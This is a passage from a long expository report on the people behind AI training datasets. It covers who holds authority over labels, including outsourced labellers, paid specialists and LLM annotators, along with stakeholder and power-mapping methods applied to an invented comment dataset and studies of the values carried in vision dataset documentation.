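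Managers influenced what the researchers heard. Eva had assured them that the people she proposed for interviews spoke good English, but many couldn't speak it well enough to give detailed answers, and in some interviews another informant translated. When these labellers called a label obvious, they may have meant it, or they may have lacked the words or the confidence to say more. Confidentiality agreements also kept details out of the papers, including the exact damage labels for the Spanish cars. In Venezuela, the researchers recruited through workers' groups on Facebook and Discord, so they probably interviewed more people who used shared guides than a random sample would have contained.

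The fieldwork is good evidence of who had the right to settle a label and how they enforced it, but none of the studies counted how many labels would have been different if the workers had decided. For a task such as outlining cars, the share may well be closer to one in a thousand than one in five.

### Workers study their own workplaces

Miceli came to doubt this kind of research for another reason. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, she writes that she had built a career on data workers' stories while their conditions stayed the same. In the project she then started, data workers choose the questions, investigate their own workplaces and decide how to present the results. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues report in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* that 25 workers from ten countries took part between 2023 and 2025 and produced 21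 works, including reports, comics, podcasts and documentaries. The project paid them as researchers and let them keep ownership of what they made.

Some of the inquiries directly concern data quality. Yasser Alrayes and a worker using the pseudonym Ruba linked poor conditions and insufficient training to poor labels. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan examined how social media companies failed to hire enough moderators or protect their mental health as genocidal content spread during the 2020–2022 war in Tigray. In these inquiries, labellers can describe such problems without a manager choosing who speaks, and they can remain anonymous.

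But the project accepted only data workers who already had some involvement in organising their colleagues. They know a lot about disputes at work and probably have stronger complaints than average. The labellers Eva proposed mostly found the labels self-evident, while the workers in the Inquiry documented wage theft and abuse. Neither group represents data workers in general. Miceli also admits to doubting daily how much the organisers should edit the workers' drafts, since each suggestion could make a piece easier to read but less authentic.

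### Specialists who write the standard

By 2026, some data workers were earning far more than anyone at Emérita. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised US$400 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade AI models. Mercor, a company in this market, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80 per cent of them in the United States, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, an average of roughly US$133 each. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people who do such work as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and employees with a second job.

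Their tasks have changed as well as their pay. A computer can check whether a program runs, but it has no comparable test for a good legal brief or advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write one. Josh Dzieza spoke to dozens of these professionals for a feature in The Verge. One of them, a former journalist who goes by Katya, also appears in a Chinese version of the feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). She joined several hundred people who wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal.

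Katya was helping to write the standard, which gave her a kind of influence that Ali lacked. But she didn't know whose model she was training, because her managers spoke only of "the client". Other workers reviewed what she wrote. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. Another contractor, in a first-person account on Longreads, describes losing seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, each time without explanation. Specialists like these can shape individual criteria, but they can't make the client keep those criteria, and they may no longer be on the project when someone asks what a criterion meant.

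AI companies also choose labellers who already accept their standards. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their choices of values, quotes Meta's account of screening labellers for one of its language models. Meta tested, among other things, whether they agreed with its guidelines on sensitive topics. It didn't report how many labellers there were or who they were, and readers of its documentation can't tell whether anyone else would agree with those guidelines.

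### When a model does the labelling

Language models now do much of the simpler labelling that used to require many crowdworkers. Typically, someone gives the model the labelling guidelines and an item, and the model returns a label. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) used this set-up in specialised fields and scored the models by comparing their labels with those of human experts. The people who wrote the guidelines and the experts who supplied the reference labels therefore set the standard together.

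If the invented platform company replaced its 120 labellers with a language model, the company's definition of abuse would determine the labels for easy comments. For comments the guidelines don't resolve, such as an insult between friends, the label would depend on the model's training. The company that developed the model and the people who labelled its training data would then influence the dataset, even though nobody at the platform had decided that they should.

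*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites research from 2023 and 2024 in which small changes to a prompt shifted a model's labels, and in which models did worse on subjective tasks such as hate speech. Current models may be steadier, but *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) still recommends checking a model's labels afresh for each new task, which requires reference labels from people. Whoever sets these reference labels, commonly called a gold standard, now has much of the authority over what a label says.

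*NepPlural* (2026), a dataset of online comments about migration from Nepal, openly states its makers' decision to treat the judgement of native speakers, rather than agreement among models, as correct. Three native Nepali speakers independently labelled the same 300 comments in four respects, and the majority label became the standard. In 72 of the 1,200 resulting decisions (6 per cent), all three chose different labels, and adjudication settled the matter. The native speakers had far more authority than the labellers in Sofia, but they still followed a shared guideline and answered questions framed by the dataset's makers.

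Other teams let the gold standard decide who may label at all. For *D2VBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle everyday value dilemmas, labellers needed a master's degree or higher and "no obvious value biases". They also had to label 50 samples and reach a Cohen's kappa above 0.75 against the gold standard. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

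If two labels are equally common, chance alone produces 50 per cent agreement, so a candidate would have to match the gold standard on at least 44 of the 50 samples. This is a sensible way to find people who have understood a task, but on questions about values it can also exclude people who understood the task and disagreed with the gold standard.

Experts don't always write the labelling rules themselves any more. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a method in which several models label the same material and experts review only the cases where the models disagree. The models then use the experts' comments to revise the codebook (the detailed labelling guidelines). The revised codebook outperformed one that experts had written by hand. This method makes good use of scarce expertise, but no expert will see a case that all the models get wrong in the same way.

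Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a useful way to say what a labeller's judgement is for. RLHF, or reinforcement learning with human feedback, is a training method in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its later behaviour. Coyne distinguishes three roles for the people who give the ratings:

| Role | What the labeller does | What the designers may do if they disagree |
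|---|---|---|
| Extension | Answers as the designers would | Overrule the labeller freely |
| Evidence | Provides information about a fact or a community's views | Weigh the judgement, as they would other evidence |
| Authority | Helps decide, as part of a representative group | Treat the group's decision as binding, within limits |

Most of the labellers in Buenos Aires, Sofia and Venezuela were extensions of the requester, and so is a model that applies a company's guidelines. A model could also provide evidence of what a community thinks, if someone checks it against members of that community. It can't serve as an authority, because in Coyne's account that role depends on a random or representative selection of people and on the designers' consent. A company that replaces its labellers with a model therefore still decides what the labels say, unless it lets someone else write the gold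 standard and agrees to accept the result.

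## How can a team map the people behind a dataset and the power each holds?

Before a dataset team can record who decided what, it has to find out who was involved, including people it has never met. The usual method is stakeholder analysis, in which a team lists everyone who affects a project or is affected by it, then compares their claims and influence. Lemke, Beier and Hanger-Kopp, in *Exploring procedural justice in stakeholder identification using a systematic mapping approach*, trace the method to business studies in the 1980s and 1990s, where it was meant to help managers handle the competing interests around a firm. Researchers in health, politics and environmental science adopted it later. Its origin still affects how it works, because managers have good reason to attend first to people who can cause trouble.

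### Ranking people by influence

The simplest version is the power-interest grid. A team divides a square into four and places each party according to how much power it has over the project and how much interest it takes in it. Each quarter comes with standard advice. For the invented dataset of 60,000 comments, the grid might look like this:

| | Low interest | High interest |
|---|---|---|
| **High power** | Keep satisfied: the finance director who approves the budget | Manage closely: a large advertiser that dislikes appearing next to abuse |
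| **Low power** | Monitor: the people who wrote the comments | Keep informed: the 120 labellers |

The people who wrote the comments fall in the corner that gets the least effort. They show no interest because most of them don't know that the company copied their words. But the finished software may one day delete what they write, so they have a good deal at stake. "Interest" can mean curiosity or a stake, and a team that plots only curiosity will treat uninformed people as unconcerned.

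In 1997 the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood published a finer scheme, the salience model, which is meant to explain how much attention managers give to each party. It classifies parties by power, legitimacy and urgency. Power is the ability to make a company do something it otherwise wouldn't. A claim has legitimacy if people generally regard it as proper, and urgency if it matters a great deal to the party and can't wait. A party can have one, two or all three attributes, which makes seven classes.

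| Class | Attributes | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | A newspaper that could embarrass the company but hasn't noticed the project |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | The people who wrote the comments |
| Demanding | Urgency | A user banned for threats who emails the company every day |
| Dominant | Power, legitimacy | The finance director |
| Dangerous | Power, urgency | A hacker who threatens to leak the comments |
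| Dependent | Legitimacy, urgency | Labellers who think a guideline is wrong and have to apply it today |
| Definitive | All three | The advertiser, once it threatens to leave |

Managers give more attention to parties with more attributes, so the advertiser comes first. The labellers have a legitimate and urgent claim but need somebody else's power to advance it. Their position may be weaker still, because the attributes count only if managers perceive them. Two of the three platforms that Miceli and Posada studied gave workers no space for comments. If the invented company used similar software, its managers would see no urgent claim, and the labellers would fall into the same class as the people who wrote the comments.

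This is a convincing description of how managers behave, but it is a poor guide to whom a dataset team should consult or mention. Labellers and data subjects rank low precisely because they lack power, so a team that followed the ranking would reproduce the inequality it set out to document. The team could still keep the ranking as evidence of who got the managers' attention, if it chose its interviewees some other way.

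### Starting with the people affected

Value sensitive design, an approach to technology dating from the mid-1990s, offers one alternative. It separates direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. *Value Sensitive Design*, an early account of the approach, gives the example of computerised medical records. Designers often thought about the hospitals, insurers, doctors and nurses who would use the records, but too little about the privacy of the patients described in them.

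The same work describes a study in which passers-by were in a position much like that of data subjects. Kahn and colleagues covered an office window with a large screen showing a live view of the plaza outside, to find out whether a picture of nature would do people as much good as a real view. They realised early on that people crossing the plaza were appearing on the screen without knowing it, so they surveyed 750 of them and interviewed another 30. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, whether the picture went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and whether one person or millions would see it. A study of the office workers alone would have missed this. The invented platform company could run a similar survey quite cheaply, since it can presumably message its own users.

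Direct stakeholders may have little power. The labellers are direct stakeholders in the dataset because they work with it, but they have no say over the categories. They may never use the finished software, which would make them indirect stakeholders in it. A team therefore needs to state whether it is analysing the dataset or the software.

In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) ask designers to give a reason for including each group, and consider it equally important to explain why they left others out. A dataset team could do this without drawing a diagram. It could write, for example, "We did not ask the people who wrote the comments, because the launch date left no time," and readers could judge whether the reason was good enough. Such explanations are often missing. Lemke and colleagues cite a review of environmental studies in which a third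 explained neither who the stakeholders were nor why the researchers had included them.

The Swiss systems theorist Werner Ulrich went further and asked who ought to be involved. His method, critical systems heuristics, consists of twelve questions about where people draw the boundaries of a project. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, arrange them in four groups of three, on motivation, control, knowledge and legitimacy. Nine questions concern people who are involved, and the three on legitimacy concern people whom the project affects without involving them. A user answers every question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be, which makes 24 answers. BetterEvaluation's *Critical system heuristics*, a guide for people who evaluate projects, recommends looking closely at the differences between the two. Five of the questions, put in plainer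 words, might produce these answers for the invented dataset:

| Question | How things are | How someone might think they ought to be |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | The company and its advertisers | Also the people who receive abuse |
| What counts as success? | Software that agrees with the majority label | Less abuse, and few harmless comments deleted |
| Who decides? | The manager who wrote the guidelines | The manager together with labellers and users |
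| Whose knowledge counts? | The manager's and the engineers' | Also that of labellers who know the slang |
| Who represents people who may be harmed but aren't involved? | Nobody | Someone whom the platform's users choose |

Ulrich and Reynolds call the person in the last row a "witness". Most datasets have no witness, and a team can record that in one word. The right-hand column is harder, because a manager and a banned user would fill it in differently. Ulrich and Reynolds expect such differences, because they think people often talk past each other after drawing different boundaries without realising it. They want outsiders to be able to use the questions to challenge professionals. If a team fills in the right-hand column without outsiders, the answers will mostly reflect the team's own views.

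The team should also examine itself. The Alan Turing Institute's *Reflect on Purpose, Positionality and Power* gives research teams a long list of questions for this. Some are about imbalances between the team and the communities it affects. Others are about who else influences how the team gets its data, and whether its own organisation gives people opportunities to voice concerns. The team should consider that last question early, because a junior engineer at the invented company may understand who defined abuse and still be reluctant to link her boss to the problem on the map.

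The institute also worked with the UK Ministry of Justice on a *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet* (2025). A team uses it to identify the most and least powerful groups, and then to choose how far each should take part. The four levels are inform, consult, partner and empower. In the booklet, both informing and consulting count as giving people little agency. If the invented company surveys its labellers about the guidelines and remains free to ignore the answers, it has only consulted them. For a partnership, the labellers would also have to help decide what the survey was about. Naming the level in a dataset record is useful because "we involved the labellers" could mean any of the four.

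### From a list to a map

Community organisers have long used power maps to show who can overrule whom, which a list of stakeholders doesn't show. According to CNTR's *Power Mapping*, a project page from a technology research centre at Brown University, a mapmaker asks who can make or resist a change, how much power they have, what kind it is and how they are related. The result is often a set of bubbles joined by lines. If the parties are spread over several countries, the mapmaker can place them on a geographic map. CNTR plans to do this for the AI industry, including the supply chain of data-labelling work.

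Organisers make such maps to decide whom to put pressure on. *Method 'Power Mapping'* (commonspace, 2024) describes power mapping as a method marginalised groups can use themselves to work out who controls the resources they depend on and what they might do about it. A company that maps its own dataset has a different motive, and probably won't search as hard for ways others could force it to change.

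The question about kinds of power is the hardest to answer without some vocabulary. *A Social Designer's Field Guide to Power Literacy* (Goodwill, 2020) names five kinds of power in design projects, three of which transfer easily to datasets. Access power is influence over who takes part, goal power is influence over how the project starts and frames its problem, and role power is influence over who gets which role. On one of Goodwill's worksheets, the team puts the people most affected by the problem in an inner ring and the others further out. The team then circles whoever started the project in red and whoever framed the problem in green, and checks which rings the colours fall in. For the invented dataset, both colours would fall on the company, outside the inner ring.

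### Benjamin's rings

In *Centring the Margins*, Benjamin (2025) developed a more detailed map for AI systems. It also starts with the people most affected, placing them in the centre, with the most marginalised closest to the middle. The next ring holds technical objects, such as algorithms and datasets. Around that is a ring for labour, meaning everyone whose work makes the system possible. The outermost ring is for influence, which includes decision-makers and organisations but also ideas, such as the belief that technology can solve a social problem.

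Benjamin considered putting the technical objects outside the circle, but thought this would make technology appear to surround and determine everything else. The boundaries between rings are deliberately loose. A casual data worker and a well-paid lead designer in Silicon Valley both belong to labour, though they have little else in common.

Four domains of power, which Benjamin takes from Patricia Hill Collins's matrix of domination, divide the rings into quarters:

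- **Structural** power works through society-wide arrangements such as laws and global supply chains.
- **Disciplinary** power works through institutions, especially their bureaucracy and surveillance.
- **Cultural** power works through ideas and norms that limit which decisions people consider.
- **Interpersonal** power works through the way individuals treat one another from day to day.

A dashed line between items stands for a link that is missing, incomplete or ineffective, and a double line for especially strong influence. Arrowheads show the direction in which power acts, which can be the opposite of the direction in which data move. In Benjamin's diagram of live facial recognition, an arrow runs from the cameras to the public, because being watched changes people's situation, even though the data move from the public to the cameras. Grey cross-hatching marks unknowns, and dotted red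 marks points of intervention, where somebody could contest or change the system.

Benjamin recommends filling in a map with existing material, such as company records, technical documents, privacy policies, journalism and answers to freedom of information requests, rather than extracting new data from marginalised groups. One of Benjamin's three maps shows what can happen when these sources run out. It covers an algorithm that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used to look for possible fraud among people who applied for an advance on their welfare payments. The algorithm learned from past claims and flagged new ones for a human reviewer, which could lead to a rejected claim or prosecution.

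On the map, a double line marks the strong influence of political discourse on the department. The centre is meant for the people most harmed, but one item there reads "Impacted groups (unknown)". The department had answered a freedom of information request with a heavily redacted report, which confirmed that there was bias but not what it was or whom it affected. Benjamin found no detailed impact assessment and no entry in the government's register of algorithms. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, had warned about bias, and Benjamin says the department and ministers ignored or overrode it.

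The unknowns are the main finding here. Someone writing a prose account might have left out the missing group, but that is hard to do in a map built around it. The gap shows which document someone would need to obtain and who has it, but not who suffered from the bias or how badly.

Benjamin's claim that power increases towards the edge is a reasonable starting assumption, but another of the three maps qualifies it. In 2020 England's exam regulator used an algorithm to replace exams cancelled during the pandemic, and it lowered about 39 per cent of grades. Students belong at the centre of that map, but their protests, along with legal challenges and press coverage, led the government to withdraw the results. A team that relies too heavily on the rings may leave out the outward arrows that show this kind of influence.

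### The invented dataset, step by step

Benjamin designed the method for AI systems, so a dataset team has to adapt it. The map of Police Scotland's proposed facial recognition shows the training dataset as one item and "data workers" as another. A dataset team has to map that small part in more detail. It also has to decide who counts as affected when the software that will use the data may not exist yet.

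For the invented dataset, the team starts in the middle with the people who wrote the comments and the people the comments insult. The technical ring contains the platform, the labelling software, the guidelines, the rule that the majority label wins and the finished file. The labour ring contains the 120 labellers, the outsourcing firm's project manager and the company's engineers. The team also puts the labellers in the middle because they spend hours reading abuse. The outer ring contains the finance director, the head of the outsourcing firm, the advertiser and the company manager who chose the two categories and wrote the guidelines. Its cultural quarter also includes the idea that every comment has one correct label.

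The team next draws the decisions as arrows. A double line runs from the manager to the guidelines and on to the labellers, because a change to the definition of abuse could alter any of the 60,000 final labels. The arrow from one labeller to the finished file represents much less power, because an average labeller casts 1,500 of the 180,000 votes, about 0.8 per cent, and two colleagues can outvote her on any comment.

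The team then asks who can say no. The manager can reject a batch of labels, and the finance director can stop the project. The outsourcing firm can refuse the work if it can afford to lose the contract. A labeller can resign. Someone who wrote a comment can delete it from the platform, but the copy in the dataset remains, so the team draws the commenter's link to the dataset as a dashed line.

The advertiser pays the company, the company pays the outsourcing firm, and the firm pays the labellers. Instructions also pass from the company to the firm to the labellers. Objections have trouble moving the other way, partly because anyone who passes one on is criticising whoever pays them. The team should also note what work nobody pays for, such as discussing disputed comments.

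Access to documents is easier to show in a table:

| | Contract | Guidelines | Individual votes | Finished file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company manager | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firm's project manager | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labellers | No | Yes | Their own | No |
| People who wrote the comments | No | No | No | No |
| Later users of the dataset | No | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

The labellers can see the rule but not how their colleagues applied it, so one who is often outvoted may never find out. Later users have the finished file, but the company decides whether they can also see what "abusive" meant.

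Last, the team marks what it doesn't know. Perhaps nobody knows whether the manager at the company read the questions that labellers sent to the firm's project manager, whether the advertiser influenced the definition of abuse, or whether moderators had removed the worst comments before the company copied the rest. The team cross-hatches each gap and, ideally, names a document or the job title of someone who could fill it. Two obvious places to intervene are the route for questions about the guidelines and the decision on whether to keep all 180,000 votes. Both are easy to change while the project is running, but once somebody has deleted the votes, the team can only record that they existed.

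### A map from a real project

A team that draws its own map may draw a rather tidy one. In November 2021 researchers held online workshops with Action Data, the Sofia outsourcing firm, and the people on either side of it in the data production process. *Documenting Data Production Processes* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2022) includes the participants' map. The client, a team at a Nordic university, wanted to detect people falling into the water at a harbour and needed someone to label the people and vehicles in its thermal surveillance video.

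The map shows a professor, two doctoral researchers and outside partners on the client's side. The partners partly funded the system and would use it. For Action Data, the map shows a project manager, a quality analyst and other staff. Action Data had passed the labelling to a partner organisation in Syria, which the researchers call Ranua. A supervisor at Ranua chose the team and set its internal timetable. The labellers come after the supervisor on the map.

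One note on the map reads, "This workflow is shaped like a pyramid". Another is a question about whether labellers take part in documentation. They do so only when somebody requests it. They received the guidelines in Arabic translation, but not the other project documents. Ranua itself contributed only to the report written after a project ended.

Some of the notes are about effort and money. Crowded scenes took more concentration, and poor image quality doubled the work. If a job was harder than expected, the intermediaries could ask the client for a higher payment or fewer videos, and "if clients are kind" they would agree. On the invented map, this would be a dashed line from the labellers to the budget, but the real participants' phrase is better because it shows that the outcome depended on goodwill. Someone also asked why there was no label for animals and was told that the client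 didn't need one.

The invented example has only one outsourcing firm, while the harbour project had a second organisation between the firm and the labellers. A team should therefore ask whom the outsourcing firm hires in turn, because an objection can get lost at each extra organisation.

It isn't entirely clear who drew which part of the map. According to the main account of the workshops, the mapping took place in the first session, which the clients did not attend, but the caption describes it as a map of the three groups in the second session, which they did attend. Arabic-speaking labellers took part through interpreters. Managers were present at both sessions, so the remark about the pyramid carries some weight because someone made it in front of them. The map doesn't name the speaker, and leaving the name out was probably wise with managers in the room.

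### Three objections to maps

A map can go out of date quickly. When the researchers first visited Action Data in 2019, it employed refugees living in Bulgaria as contractors. By November 2021, workers in Syria were doing 90 per cent of its projects through Ranua. A map from the first visit would have shown the wrong country and left out Ranua. In an Austrian project on climate risks, Lemke and colleagues dealt with this problem by keeping a table behind their map and logging when and how they added each entry. A dataset team could do the same and date every version. The log may be more informative than the map because it can record changes, such as the labellers losing direct contact with the client halfway through.

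Maps also depend on who draws them. Benjamin accepts this, describes each map as a story told from a particular position, and expects other groups to produce different ones. Nobody seems to have tested how much the maps would differ. If two teams mapping the same system disagreed about everything, a reader would learn more about the teams than about the system. Benjamin's three examples show that the method can organise a lot of material, but they don't show that two teams would agree on where the power lies.

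People who choose stakeholders also tend to pick those they already know, which researchers call the problem of the usual suspects. Lemke and colleagues cite a review in which only 4 per cent of studies set out to include marginalised groups. Their own project was about people vulnerable to floods and heat, but they lacked the resources to involve them directly and turned to organisations and experts instead. At a workshop, they handed round a printed draft of their map and asked what was missing, but nobody added anyone. The researchers suggest that there was too little time and room for the exercise, though a map that looks finished probably discourages additions as well.

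It would be better to give the invented company's managers and labellers separate blank sheets. If the managers draw a solid line for questions about the guidelines and the labellers draw a dashed one, the team can investigate why they differ. It shouldn't merge the two drawings into a compromise, because the disagreement is evidence about how the project worked. Separate drawings also make it easier for labellers to include their own managers.

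The most serious objection to mapping is that even a good map can be used to hurt people. A team would be right to record the Venezuelan crowdworkers' Facebook and Discord groups as a source of power for the workers, but a platform that wanted to close the groups could use that record to find them. Organisers usually keep their maps to themselves, whereas a dataset record may be open to anyone, including the requester.

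Lemke and colleagues kept two versions of their map, one for working with stakeholders and an anonymised one for publication. With a dataset, even the working version could be dangerous if the outsourcing firm can open it, so somebody outside the firm should hold the names. The published map can use job titles for people with authority and a single item for all 120 labellers. This makes it less precise about the labellers, some of whom surely have more influence than others. It can still be specific about the manager who defined abuse, whose post only one person fills and whose decision affected every label.

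## How can values be traced through a dataset's documents and design choices?

A power map of the invented comment dataset can show that one manager defined abuse, but not what the manager was trying to protect. A team can look for that by value-tracing, which means following a value from a stated aim, through a rule or design choice, to its effect on the data, or working back from the data to the source. The team needs a fairly precise idea of what it means for a dataset to carry a value, because a file of comments and labels can't hold values as a person does.

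### What it means for a dataset to carry a value

Philosophers of technology often say that an object embodies a value if its designers made it to promote that value and its proper use tends to do so. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to hold back floods, and it does. Someone can kill with a bread knife, but the knife doesn't embody killing, because nobody designed it for that.

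This definition is a little too strict for datasets, because their makers often adopt categories or habits without thinking about them. It's more useful to say that a dataset carries a value if the choices behind it favour that value in the finished data, whether or not anyone intended this. Low cost and keeping a customer happy both count, since the value needn't be admirable.

The values in a dataset can mean the values its makers state, the values their decisions serve, or the values a reader infers the makers hold. The invented platform company might state that its dataset will make conversation safer. Its majority rule saves money, so that decision serves low cost. A reader might then infer that the company cares more about money than about its labellers' opinions, but this could be wrong, because an engineer may have copied the rule from an earlier project without thinking about cost.

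Each claim needs different evidence. A quotation is enough to show what the company stated. To find out what a rule serves, a team has to compare the resulting data with the data another rule would have produced. Inferring what people cared about requires an argument, and most research on the values in datasets consists of such arguments.

### Reading 114 publications

The largest study of this kind is *Do Datasets Have Politics?* by Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021). They identified the tasks covered in 50,694 computer vision papers and found 487 datasets that researchers used for those tasks. They selected the 13 datasets with more than 4,000 citations each and sampled another 100, in proportion to how many showed faces, bodies or other things. Because they counted the main papers on one dataset, ImageNet, separately, their sample contained 114 publications on 113 datasets, dating from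 1994 to 2020.

They then coded the documentation by recording answers to the same 95 questions for every dataset, such as whether the makers described their labellers and whether anyone could still download the data. Besides the papers, they consulted websites, slides and the datasets themselves. They also collected every sentence in which the makers expressed a view about what mattered, such as that labels should be "accurate", and grouped these sentences by theme.

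| What the documentation covers | Count |
|---|---|
| Labelling by people | 63 of 114 |
| Demographics of those labellers | 5 of 63 |
| Whether the labellers received pay | 4 of 63 |
| Social make-up of the people pictured | 41 of 100 |
| Ethics review | 5 of 100 |
| Privacy | 5 of 100 |
| A new algorithm in the same publication | 97 of 114 |

Scheuerman and colleagues concluded from both the counts and the themes that computer vision researchers prefer efficiency to care, universality to context, impartiality to positionality, and model work to data work.

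The evidence for the first preference includes a team that reported labelling its whole dataset on Mechanical Turk for less than US$250. This shows that the team liked to save money, but not that it would have sacrificed anything important to do so. A dataset of faces before and after plastic surgery is better evidence, because its makers chose between two conflicting values. They wrote that privacy concerns made such pictures extremely hard to get, and then collected them from the web. CAFE, a dataset of children's facial expressions, reflects the opposite choice, since its makers asked parents for consent and submitted the project to ethics review.

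Scheuerman and colleagues use "universality" to mean the belief that a large and varied dataset can stand for the world in general. One team called its software for estimating people's ages "universal" because internet images are diverse. The makers of Labeled Faces in the Wild were more careful, and said that no distribution of faces is natural for every purpose.

Dataset makers also tended to treat people's judgement as a source of error. The team behind PASCAL VOC, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, called the pictures "unbiased" because no computer vision researcher had taken or selected them, even though somebody had still decided what to photograph and upload. One exception is the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, the set of faces that Buolamwini and Gebru used to test commercial software. Its makers explained how they chose the faces and reported that a dermatologist had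 supplied the reference labels.

The last preference is less clear-cut than it sounds. On average, the publications devoted 41 per cent of their paragraphs to the dataset, and a slight majority (59 of 114) presented the dataset as their main contribution. Researchers may instead value making data more than looking after them. Of the 69 publications that gave a web address for the data, only 46 had one that still worked, and just one dataset was in an institutional repository.

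### What silence can prove

Several of these findings depend on what the makers left out. Scheuerman and colleagues took omissions, too, as signs of what people do and don't value. But 59 of the 63 publications with human labelling don't mention pay, which could mean, among other things, that the labellers worked for nothing, that the makers didn't care what they earned, or that the field didn't expect anyone to report it.

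The first can't be true in general, because many of the labellers came from Mechanical Turk, where requesters pay for each task. The third is close to certain, since reviewers and editors accepted these publications without the information. Only the second concerns values, and whether it holds depends on how likely a team that cared about pay would have been to mention it.

Suppose that half of all teams care about their labellers' pay. If 20 per cent of those teams mention it, compared with 2 per cent of the others, then 80 per cent of the first group and 98 per cent of the second leave it out. A reader who finds no mention of pay should raise the probability that the team didn't care from 50 to only about 55 per cent:

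0.98 / (0.98 + 0.80) ≈ 0.55

Now suppose that a form asks about pay directly, and that 95 per cent of the teams that care answer, along with 40 per cent of the others. A blank answer then raises the probability to about 92 per cent:

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 0.92

These percentages are invented, but they show why the same omission can mean much more in one document than in another. The median dataset in the sample came out in 2011, seven years before the first datasheets, when hardly anybody was asking about labellers, so an omission from that time is weak evidence about a particular team. An omission is stronger evidence now that NeurIPS's guidance includes a question about crowdworkers' pay.

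Scheuerman and colleagues partly accept this, because they attribute the gaps to the field's institutions as well as to individual authors. Their inference holds up well as a claim about what computer vision rewarded, but using it against the makers of any one dataset without asking them would be unfair.

### Following the people in the pictures

Conditions of use are better evidence of values than omissions, because someone had to decide what needed protecting. Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023) examined such conditions in *From Human to Data to Dataset*, a study of 125 vision datasets of people, drawn from websites, streets and other public sources. They asked whether someone could find out that a dataset included their picture and do something about it.

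Among the dataset teams Scheuerman and colleagues studied, only two mentioned getting consent, and one of these had asked the owners of the photographs, who weren't necessarily the people in them. Three offered to remove pictures on request, but two of those made the offer to copyright owners. Of the 109 datasets collected from the web, 36 mentioned the licences or copyright of the original images. Scheuerman and colleagues caution against reading too much into an unmentioned licence, and the same caution applies to unmentioned consent.

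The conditions of use show the makers' values more clearly. Of the 125 datasets, 62 came with a licence or terms of use, 48 prohibited commercial use, 16 freed the makers from legal liability, and only three prohibited violations of ethics or privacy. The makers more often wrote rules to protect themselves than to protect the people pictured. Some may have copied standard wording from a university's lawyers, in which case the terms would still serve the same values but would reveal more about the university than about the researchers.

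A few dataset makers also explained why they thought consent was unnecessary. One team took its pictures from Hot-or-Not, a website where strangers rated people's looks, and wrote that users who submit a photograph "waive their privacy expectations". A reader can dispute this argument, for example by asking how many of the pictures were uploaded by someone else. The statement is also good evidence that the team considered privacy and decided it didn't require consent. If the team hadn't mentioned privacy, a reader couldn't tell whether it had considered the issue.

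The 2023 study doesn't independently confirm the 2021 one. Both have the same first author, the later codebook began as a version of the earlier one, and 22 of the 125 datasets had been in the earlier sample.

### How a choice comes to seem obvious

People rarely defend a choice that everyone around them takes for granted, so counting statements won't reveal it. Genealogy, a method Foucault developed from Nietzsche, is meant for such cases. Researchers who use it reconstruct the circumstances in which a practice arose and ask what made it seem obvious at the time.

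In *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, Denton, Hanna, Amironesei and colleagues (2021) applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images in about 20,000 categories. A neural network won the 2012 ImageNet competition, which helped make such networks the dominant approach in machine learning. Denton and colleagues studied fifteen papers, talks, slide decks and articles, most of them by or about the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the dataset's other creators.

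When Li was a junior professor at Princeton, the linguist Christiane Fellbaum told her about an abandoned plan to find a picture for every concept in WordNet, a large database that arranges English words by meaning. Li's team took its categories mostly from WordNet's nouns and used them as search terms to collect images from the web. Because the list of words already existed, the team didn't have to decide whether a photograph could show what each word meant. The categories for people came to include "Bad Person" and "Drug Addict". The method treated "Bad Person" the same way as "trout", so nobody had to believe that badness is visible in a photograph for the category to be included.

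Most of the images the search engines returned were wrong, so someone had to check them. The team calculated that undergraduates would need 19 years to do this. It also considered having an algorithm do part of the sorting, but decided this would limit the quality of the labels. Instead, 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers in 167 countries checked whether each image showed what it was supposed to, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

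That system makes sense if everyone sees the same thing in a picture. An earlier experiment had given Li evidence for something like this: people could describe a photograph after seeing it for a fraction of a second. In a 2012 talk she showed one student's description and remarked, to laughter, that the student was "not special". If no viewer is special, a requester can use whoever is quickest and cheapest, and has no reason to record who they were. Denton and colleagues therefore call the lack of information about ImageNet's workers structural. This argument is stronger than one that only counts what is missing, because it explains the omission by a belief for which there is other evidence.

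They go too far, though, in saying that there is no universal way of naming what we see. Most adults anywhere could confirm that a photograph shows a banana, whatever they call it. ImageNet's team could sensibly assume that viewers were interchangeable for many of its categories, but the assumption failed when the team extended it to judgements about people.

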